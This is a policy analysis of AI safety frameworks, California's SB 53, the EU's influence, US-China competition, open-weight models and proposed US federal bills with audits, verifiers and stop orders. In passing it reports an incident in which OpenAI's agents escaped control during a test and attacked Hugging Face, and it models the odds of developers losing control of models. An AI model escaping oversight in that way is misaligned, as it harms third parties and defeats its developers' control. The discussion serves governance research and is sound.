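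This would close a gap, and it would have applied to OpenAI's own accident. But OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident. The model's conduct would have to be capable of both getting past another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. An agent that broke into only OpenAI's own network would not qualify, nor would one that took a hospital's website offline without reading any private data. OpenAI would also have found the duty it was asking for hard to avoid in practice after July, and the duty would bind its competitors as well.

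The pledges seem to have made a light law easier to pass and a stricter one harder. We can't know whether California would have passed a tougher law, or none, if no company had published a framework. But lawmakers mostly required only what the leading companies already did voluntarily, and OpenAI asked them to go further only after a serious accident. The chemical and nuclear industries also changed course after accidents.

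### Did the frameworks become more specific or more vague?

No one seems to have published a systematic comparison of frameworks before and after SB 53 took effect. One would be fairly easy to make, because METR's survey of twelve frameworks dates from December 2025, the month before. Researchers could look for the same nine elements in the current versions, though they would also need to compare how firm the wording is.

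So far there are only individual cases, and they are mixed. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more specific than its older policy in some ways. It adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks covered, and it commits OpenAI to assigning every model a risk tier. Its four risk categories are the ones singled out in the EU's code of practice, so European law probably contributed at least as much to these changes as California's did. But if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI continued to publish assessments under the older policy after writing the new one.

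OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. Like Anthropic's separate legal documents, this arrangement lets a company keep an ambitious public policy while limiting what a regulator can enforce. Companies may also separate the documents simply because governments have different requirements.

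There are also signs that companies are weakening their promises. OpenAI's clarification in February narrowed the conditions under which it had to add safeguards. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. A cautious lawyer might well have recommended that, because a promise the company expects to break is riskier once a state can punish the breach. But Anthropic gave other reasons, which were convincing enough on their own, and a $1 million fine is trivial beside the cost of a long pause. Fines this small give companies little reason either to keep a difficult promise or to withdraw it.

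The AI Safety Index allows another crude comparison, because its two latest editions came out before and after the law took effect, in December 2025 and July 2026. Among the five American companies, one grade rose, two fell and two stayed the same. Among the three Chinese companies, which California would find much harder to sue, two grades fell and one stayed the same. The American companies did slightly better, but a difference this small among eight companies could easily be chance, and the grades cover much more than safety frameworks.

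## Whether the rules would have to be worldwide

California and the European Union can hold developers to some of their promises, but neither has worldwide authority. Whether that matters depends on the effect that strict rules in one place have on developers elsewhere.

Pessimists expect AI rules that apply only in some places to push talent, investment and eventually the lead in AI toward places without them. Fortune (2025) warned of a European brain drain "as AI talent migrates to more permissive environments". Optimists expect a large market's rules to spread, because companies would rather build one product than several. This is called the Brussels effect, after the city where the EU makes its rules.

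### One product for every market

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) build on the legal scholar Anu Bradford's work and distinguish two forms of the effect. In the *de facto* form, companies apply European rules to products they sell elsewhere. In the *de jure* form, other governments copy the rules. The *de facto* form is more likely when the market is large, the rules are stricter than elsewhere, the regulator is competent, customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product worse, and separate versions of the product are expensive.

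Suppose European sales are worth 20 to a developer, and complying in Europe costs 3. Selling the compliant version everywhere would cost another 4 in lost sales, while keeping a separate version for the rest of the world would cost 6. The developer would sell the compliant version everywhere. If a separate version cost only 1, the developer would keep two versions, and the rule would affect only the European one. If complying cost more than 20, the developer would leave Europe.

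For frontier AI, the cost of making a separate version for one region depends on what the rule covers. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and sells it in many countries, so a rule about training data or protecting the weights from theft affects every customer. A company can switch a feature or filter on in one region and off in another much more cheaply. European rules on testing and security are therefore likely to spread further than European rules on features.

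The prediction has barely been tested. Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about the systems the AI Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices, but Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has since postponed the duties for those systems by 16 months. For general-purpose models, Siegmann and Anderljung said only that a *de facto* effect was possible.

There are some early signs that regional rules can affect what companies do elsewhere. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers both California's law and the EU's code of practice, and Aesop Academy (2026) calls OpenAI the first major lab to publish one document for both. OpenAI is also unlikely to test a model for loss of control only for its European customers. But Anthropic published a compliance framework specifically for the California law, so one document for all regulators is not yet the norm. And if the Midas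 Project's complaint about missing risk tiers is right, OpenAI applies the practice described in its document less widely than the document itself.

The effect looks weaker among people who share models freely. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched all the public models, datasets and apps on Hugging Face, along with their discussions and edit histories, and found just over 1,500 records that mentioned the Act. The site hosts millions of items, though the Act places few duties on most of them.

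*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the AI Act's growing influence on regulation in poorer countries, but cites critics who doubt that European rules suit those countries' economies or that their governments could enforce them. American states have borrowed more from what companies already did, as CSIS found, and rules that spread this way need not become stricter.

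### Withheld products and threats to leave

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best data on whether strict rules drive products away. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta's rate was the highest, at about 26% of its releases in the EU.

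GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and withheld releases to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but the data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for these models. The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to clarify it.

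The delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from Europe. GovAI thinks American national security policy may now be the bigger barrier, because of the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

Apple's delay of its new assistant, Siri AI, in the EU is a more recent case, though it concerns a competition law. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Apple said the EU's Digital Markets Act would force it to give rival assistants access to user data without proper protection. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the act prevented the launch and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* confirms that Europeans would still get the assistant on Macs, so the company could split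 its product by device as well as by region. By October, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman regarded the delay as a way to pressure the Commission, according to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026).

Most such standoffs seem to end with the company complying. Lagercrantz, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, predicted this when Apple's earlier AI features were about to reach European iPhones, reasoning that most companies would find the market "too lucrative to ignore".

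Small companies may have a harder time with regulation. In a trade group's survey, nearly 60% of small European technology firms said regulation had delayed their products (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). But so did 44% of small American firms, and these figures are weak evidence about companies that can afford to train frontier models.

Companies may withhold a product from a market, but no leading developer is known to have relocated because of an AI safety law. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Relocating would gain a developer little. As METR explains, the Act's safety duties generally cover any company that trains a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and deploys it in the EU, so a developer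 that moved from San Francisco to Dubai would still have those duties if it deployed such a model in the EU.

If a law limited training itself, a company could escape it by training in another country. No country has such a law for frontier models, so the fact that developers haven't moved is weak evidence about what they would do under one.

### The argument from China

Americans who oppose strict rules often argue that China would take the lead if American developers slowed down. How soon that would happen depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are.

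Most of the measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap is a rough guide to the distance between the two countries. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, tracks general ability and cybersecurity separately. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models on hacking tasks for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

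| Measurement | Ability | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026: Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026: Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

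These numbers change a lot. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real American lead could be longer. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6–10 months it had been for most of 2025.

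A rule that added one month of testing to every American release would shorten a lead of 93 days to about 63. A rule that stopped American training for a year would let Chinese developers overtake well before the year ended, if they kept up their present pace. Competition from China is therefore a fairly weak argument against most of the safeguards in current frameworks, and a much stronger one against a long pause by one country.

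It is disputed whether Chinese developers could keep up their pace alone. American companies and agencies accuse them of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports Moonshot's reply that the gains of its earlier model, Kimi K3, came mainly from its own design. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defenses against copying. This improvement is evidence that Chinese progress is not all imitation, but weaker evidence than 佘 suggests, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If Chinese progress still depends heavily on copying, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too.

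China also regulates its developers. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. American federal law requires nothing comparable before a release. But much of the Chinese measures concerns political content, and they don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

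Chinese companies have published less about severe risks than American ones. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, promising to set up safety teams and red-team their models. A year later, though, METR counted twelve companies with safety frameworks, and none was Chinese.

Chinese developers' conduct varies more than their documents do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai then held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, while it finished safety work. Moonshot went further and cut its model's hacking ability. Chinese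 developers evidently respond to some of the same pressures as American ones, so it would be a mistake to assume that they would race no matter what others did.

### Why downloaded weights escape the rules

Most rules on deployment depend on the developer controlling access to the model, so that a regulator can order it to filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi. The European Commission could order the developer to recall an open-weight model, but the order would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

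Governments keep some control over the largest models because running them takes so much hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at half a byte each would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. When the model came out in July, demand overwhelmed Moonshot's own computers within three days, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Most people will therefore use such a model through a cloud company, which a government can regulate. This helps only for a while, because models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less, as Epoch AI found in 2025.

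To be effective, a rule on open-weight models has to apply before they are released. It could require developers to test their models or remove dangerous training data, or it could forbid the release of models above some level of capability. The government best placed to enforce such a rule is that of the country where the developer has its staff and computers. For the strongest open-weight models, that country is China.

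### Where the developers are

Very few countries have frontier developers, so "worldwide" rules would need fewer countries than the word suggests. The table sorts three lists by country and counts London-based Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it.

| List | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded in the AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 5 | 3 | 1 (France) |
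| Companies with published safety frameworks, December 2025 | 9 | 0 | 3 (Canada, South Korea, United Arab Emirates) |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | About 75% | About 15% | About 10% |

The first list leaves out Moonshot, which belongs near the top. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) notes that one independent index in October scored Moonshot's Kimi above the best models from OpenAI and Google and below only one Anthropic model. The supercomputer figures come from a United Nations scientific panel, as Tanner and colleagues report.

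Binding rules in the United States and China would therefore cover nearly all of the frontier. If the two governments adopted similar rules, neither country's developers could complain that the other's had an unfair advantage. American rules alone would cover most of the frontier, but not the rivals that American developers say they fear.

Strict rules in only two countries would eventually not be enough. Many more companies compete to offer models slightly behind the frontier, while Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, counts only about four substantial providers of closed models. If a closed American model reached a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models followed in July, any company in the world could build on them from then on. A thief who stole the original weights would not have to wait until July. Once the two largest countries had strict rules, developers who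 wanted to avoid them would also find the remaining 10% of computing power more attractive. France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates already have companies that might benefit.

Rules in two countries would help for a time. How long depends on how quickly others can copy the most advanced models, and on whether the two governments also guard against theft and control who may publish model weights.

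### Harms that stay inside a border

A country can deal with some harms alone. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, or a hiring system discriminates, a national regulator can order the company to fix the product or stop selling it there. The rule is meant to protect the people using the product in that country, so what the company does abroad hardly matters.

An AI-assisted cyberattack can come from anywhere. Uren (2026) describes a warning from the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose cybersecurity agencies no longer believe that anyone can restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A European ban on the model would not protect Europeans from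 attackers elsewhere, and regional bans have the same limit against biological weapons.

Rules that cover only some developers can still reduce harm that crosses borders when the danger is an accident at a developer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five American and three Chinese developers each have a 2% chance a year of losing control of a model with disastrous results. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year is about 15%. If strict rules cut the risk at each American company to 0.5%, the total falls to about 8%, and if they did the same in China, it would fall to about 4%. California could therefore make people in France safer by regulating how OpenAI runs its tests, provided the work didn't move to a less careful company.

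Rules that cover only some developers offer less protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one suitable model and will choose the least protected. If seven of eight developers have excellent filters and the eighth publishes the weights of a comparable model without any, the filters do little to stop a competent attacker. To prevent this kind of harm, the rules would have to cover every developer that can build a sufficiently dangerous model, and most of those developers are currently in two countries.

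A safeguard on the leading closed models can still delay misuse until open models catch up. Epoch AI estimates that delay at six or seven months in cybersecurity. Defenders can use the time to find and fix weaknesses with the closed model before attackers can download an equally good one. A delay helps less in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software.

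## Proposals for binding companies through national law and outside audit

Most frontier developers are American, so a US federal law would bind more of them than a law anywhere else. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, but its members and the companies had published several plans. A safety promise can fail because it is too vague to break, because nobody outside the company checks it, because there is no penalty for breaking it, or because the company is free to rewrite it. Some of the plans deal fairly well with vagueness, checking and penalties, but they do little to stop a company from rewriting its promise.

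### The plans and their progress

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
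- A company that has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years, and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period must also hire a verifier that holds a licence from the Department of Commerce.

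Seven weeks earlier, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a broader discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), with the same test of acceptable risk. It would have written existing federal programmes into law and overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers. The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules covers only transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI, but it has no end date.

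House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blocked it. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner is still pursuing the bill.

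Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would need safety plans and would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) confirms those terms and the deadlines for reporting incidents, which are normally 30 days but 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security. The 30-day deadline is longer than the ones in California, New York and Illinois.

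Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he was working on another with senators from both parties. Senate negotiators had been considering a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But bipartisan talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

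Developers have made their own proposals. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. In July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

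| Plan | Vague promises | No outside check | No penalty | Freedom to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly repaired: government sets minimum contents, and a verifier judges the largest developers' frameworks | Repaired: yearly audit, plus the verifier | Repaired: daily fines, court orders, emergency power to stop a model | Barely: the company must publish its reasons |
| Warner's September bill | Mostly repaired: a board sets technical standards | Repaired: access before release | Standards are enforceable | Partly: a company can change its plan but not the standards |
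| OpenAI's blueprint | Partly: key terms have no definition | Repaired: yearly audit and government tests | Partly: government can't block a release | Barely: disclosure, as in the state laws |
| Hassabis's standards body | Partly: common tests | Repaired for models near release | Only if developers have to belong | Partly: a company can't rewrite the common tests alone |
| Evaluators inside companies | Not repaired | Repaired while the company allows it | Bad publicity only | Not repaired |

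### A standard the company did not write

California can hold a developer only to the framework that the developer wrote. The FRONTIER Act would add minimum requirements, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue within 180 days and review every year. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would judge both whether the framework is good enough and whether the company follows it. Certification of the chemical industry's codes did not assess whether the codes were good enough.

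The verifier tests whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, and an accident with it would cost $10 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of the accident were 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fail if it were 1 in 100, an expected loss of $100 billion. Nobody can yet measure such risks well enough to tell those two cases apart, so a developer and its verifier could disagree in good faith about almost any model. The test also allows a very large risk if the benefits are large enough, even when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit.

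Warner's board would write technical standards itself, which leaves the company less room for interpretation but requires the board to know what the standards should be. OpenAI's blueprint is the vaguest of the three. Khan points out that it never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on that term. She compares this to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

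Definitions also determine whether a rule would have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. The blueprint, published the month before, called for companies to report incidents involving "deployed models", so an escape during a test would probably not have counted. The FRONTIER Act would treat any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, and give the developer 72 hours to report it. The act would also require large developers to send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

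### How an outside audit would work

An audit restrains a company only if the auditor is free to criticize it, can see the relevant evidence and can report to someone who will act. Two arrangements from late 2026 are a test of this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

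| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Access | Publication | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer, with no financial ties allowed | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed | The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days | Government or states may sue over violations |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | The same, with any important limits noted in the report | Report goes to the government and developer at once; the developer publishes a redacted copy | Developer must respond; imminent dangers go to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
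| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like | METR reports; Anthropic can't veto but can require narrow redactions | Publicity |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Each publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays | Publicity |

In all four arrangements, the company chooses who examines it. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer pay its yearly auditor but forbids it to make the payment depend on the results. The auditor could still lose future work by writing a harsh report. For example, if it earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for ten years, a harsh first report puts $45 million in later fees at risk. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as the standard remedies. If a public official assigned auditors for fixed terms, an auditor would not lose its contract for writing a harsh report.

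Khan also questions whether the auditors should be private. Certified private assessors are useful when there are too many companies for the government to examine, but there are only about five leading American labs. Government staff could examine these labs directly, would not depend on them for fees, and could more easily use classified information about weapons. Government examination seems better for the few largest developers, provided the government can hire the staff.

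The bill gives verifiers mixed incentives. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by its own willful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without some immunity, but this much would leave the threat of losing the licence as nearly the only incentive for verifiers to be careful.

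Proposals for auditor access differ mainly in whether outsiders visit a company or work inside it. A visiting auditor has to know which documents to request, while someone with employee-like access might come across a skipped test or a worried email without having known to ask for it. If METR's staff had been inside OpenAI in early 2026, they might have learned of the employees' warnings about monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face. However, outsiders who work beside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to embarrass them.

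The FRONTIER Act would give the yearly auditor broad access, but it would let the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These limits make theft less likely, but they also make it harder for the auditor to prove a disputed finding.

Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence on automated research showed that control over publication matters too. Anthropic's new agreement with METR is stronger in one respect than the earlier review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. OpenAI's right to request delays could matter a good deal, since a report published after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

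Under the bill, the verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. Officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it. Someone with the power to act on the most informative evidence would therefore see it, even if the public might not.

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR's staff have similar access but lack the authority of bank examiners, whose agencies can issue orders. METR can only publish its findings, and no law prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

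Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American developers and several Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and no wish to be lenient, but they would also have an interest in exaggerating faults and in learning how a competitor's model works.

### Penalties and orders to stop

The FRONTIER Act would set fines of up to $1 million per violation, like California's, but would count each day as a separate violation. If a developer that earns $55 million a day broke its framework to release a better model early and raised its revenue by 5%, it would gain about $2.75 million a day and pay at most $1 million, so the fine alone would not stop it. For a large developer, the bigger threat is that the bill lets the US attorney general ask a court to order the company to comply. State attorneys general could do the same if they had signed up to receive its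 reports.

If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Violating either would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No existing American law gives the government such an explicit power to stop training.

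A developer could request a hearing within the department but, except on constitutional grounds, could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed. Cruz's wish for "independent judges" is reasonable, because six weeks is a long time in this industry and an official might misuse the power against a company the government disliked. The bill would protect developers from some improvised orders, because federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure.

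Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to test the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan notes that this makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests extending the deadline instead of automatically permitting release. Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

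By September OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, according to Rubio-Licht. This is better evidence of its intentions than a general call for regulation, because the bill would create a power to stop OpenAI's models. But the bill would also override state laws, which OpenAI had long wanted, so its support doesn't show that it would accept the power to stop its models without the override.

Expulsion from the body Hassabis proposed would be as serious a penalty as expulsion from FINRA only if a law backed it, such as one barring non-members from selling frontier models. Congress would have to agree on that law too.

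Other bills rely on testing and larger minimum fines. Warner's earlier bill, from July, required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and fine companies at least $1 million a day for noncompliance (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Under both bills, the government would check models regardless of what their developers had promised, so the bills would substitute for voluntary commitments more than enforce them.

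### Lawsuits, insurers, employees and investors

Liability for accidents gives companies a reason to prevent them even without inspections. The Senate draft described by Stan includes a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Under such a duty, a company's published safety framework could become evidence of what it considered reasonable. OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket protection from liability for severe harms, but Khan points out that it does not specify what standard of care a company must meet or who could sue.

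Compulsory insurance would make developers pay now for part of a rare loss that might happen later. If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, a fair annual premium would be $10 million. A safeguard that halved the chance would save the developer $5 million a year. But insurers would have to estimate that chance without a long record of AI disasters. The saving would also be far too small to pay for a long pause.

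Employees are often the first to know when a company breaks a promise. Protecting them from retaliation is one of the easier reforms, because Congress could copy the protections in existing corporate fraud laws or in California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, report an incident confidentially, but it has no section that protects employees from dismissal. This omission is serious because the employees who warned OpenAI's executives had little reason to think they could safely go to the government.

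Once a developer sells shares to the public, shareholders could sue it for exaggerating its safeguards, because American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts. But the law is meant to protect investors from losses, and a company can satisfy it by warning that it may drop any safeguard at any time. Senator Brian Schatz, a sponsor of Warner's bill, worries more that going public could discourage safeguards. He asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

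### What each plan would have done about the promise to pause

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. Suppose each of these plans had already been in force.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have had to keep the promise for as long as it remained in the framework, and a court could have enforced it. But Anthropic could have removed the promise and published a justification within 30 days. This duty would have added almost nothing, since Anthropic did explain its reasons at the time. The bill requires a framework to describe how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It doesn't require a condition for stopping training, although the Under Secretary might have added one to the minimum requirements.

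If Anthropic had been large enough to need a verifier, the verifier could have concluded that the framework was no longer adequate without the pause. The verifier would have had seven days to report this, Anthropic another seven to describe its response, and the verifier seven more to give an opinion on that response. Anthropic would have had to answer the recommendations, but the bill leaves the question of when a company must adopt them to later regulations. An emergency order would probably not have been available either, because it requires an imminent risk, and Anthropic was worried about thresholds that its models might cross within two years.

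Warner's board could have made a pause compulsory by writing it into a technical standard. Without such a standard, Anthropic could have deleted the promise to pause from its safety plan. The 45 days of access would have helped the board examine a finished model, but the promise also covered training, which happens earlier. Hassabis's body would have had the same limitation if it tested models only before release.

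OpenAI's blueprint would have required Anthropic to explain its safety decisions and undergo a yearly audit. But after Anthropic removed the promise from its framework, the auditor would have compared its conduct with the revised version.

METR's staff could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the promise. With inside access, however, they could have told the public how close Anthropic's models were to the threshold for automated research, which the company removed at the same time, and whether Anthropic's staff had discussed that closeness when they rewrote the policy.

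A modest amendment to the FRONTIER Act would make it harder for companies to weaken their frameworks. Such a change would take effect only after 90 days and after the verifier had published an opinion on it. A company could still correct a badly designed rule, as Anthropic said it was doing, but it could not drop a safeguard just as it was about to apply. The drawback is that companies would be more cautious about what they promised.

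### Objections

Critics often say that licensing and audits protect the largest companies from competition. Khan describes the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint as a tollbooth for startups that reach the frontier. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this by exempting from its audits companies that have spent less than $1 billion on AI development in three years. For a company at that threshold, three yearly audits at $5 million each would add only 1.5% to its spending.

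Company influence over the standards is a harder problem. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measurements together with developers, and whoever defines the measurements largely decides which models count as dangerous. Khan accepts that the government needs the companies' expertise, but she wants the government to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final decision. The statute should include these protections because companies have often weakened the state bills.

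Written rules can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, although developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. A dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall outside the law. Warner's July bill avoids this problem by defining frontier models by how well they perform, or could be modified to perform, at dangerous tasks (U.S. Senate, 2026). That definition stays current longer, but a company can't know whether it applies until someone has tested the model. Using both definitions would be safer than choosing one.

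A related danger is that state rules could end before federal ones begin. The FRONTIER Act gives developers a year before they must publish a framework, and the verifiers start even later, but its limits on state laws have no delayed start. If courts applied those limits to existing laws, California might be unable to enforce SB 53 before a federal duty replaced it. States could still use general laws, such as the one behind California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal system is working.

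The lack of expert regulators is probably the most serious practical objection. Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks the shortage of qualified people, whom the companies can pay much more, will be a bigger constraint than computing power. Licensed verifiers would take over some of the government's work, but officials would still need to know enough to tell good verifiers from bad ones. The agency would have to recruit from the companies, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon its staff could return to industry. The shortage of experts is a better reason to fund a regulator than to wait, because the alternative to an inexpert regulator at present is often no regulator at all.

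Making promises enforceable may lead companies to write vaguer ones. A law can discourage this by having verifiers judge whether a framework is adequate, as well as whether the company follows it, because a verifier can then fail a framework for saying too little. Under the FRONTIER Act, the adequacy test would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. Smaller developers would face the minimum requirements and an audit of whether they had "substantially complied" with their own frameworks, so they would still have good reason to keep their commitments vague.

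## Proposals for agreements between companies and between governments

A federal law could make American developers keep their promises, but each would still fear falling behind a competitor that had promised nothing. Agreements among developers, or among the governments that regulate them, are meant to remove that fear by having everyone hold back together.

### "We will if they will"

Anthropic and OpenAI already make some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do, but each company decides for itself whether its rivals have met the condition. A joint commitment could specify in advance who has to take part, what they have to do and who judges whether they have done it.

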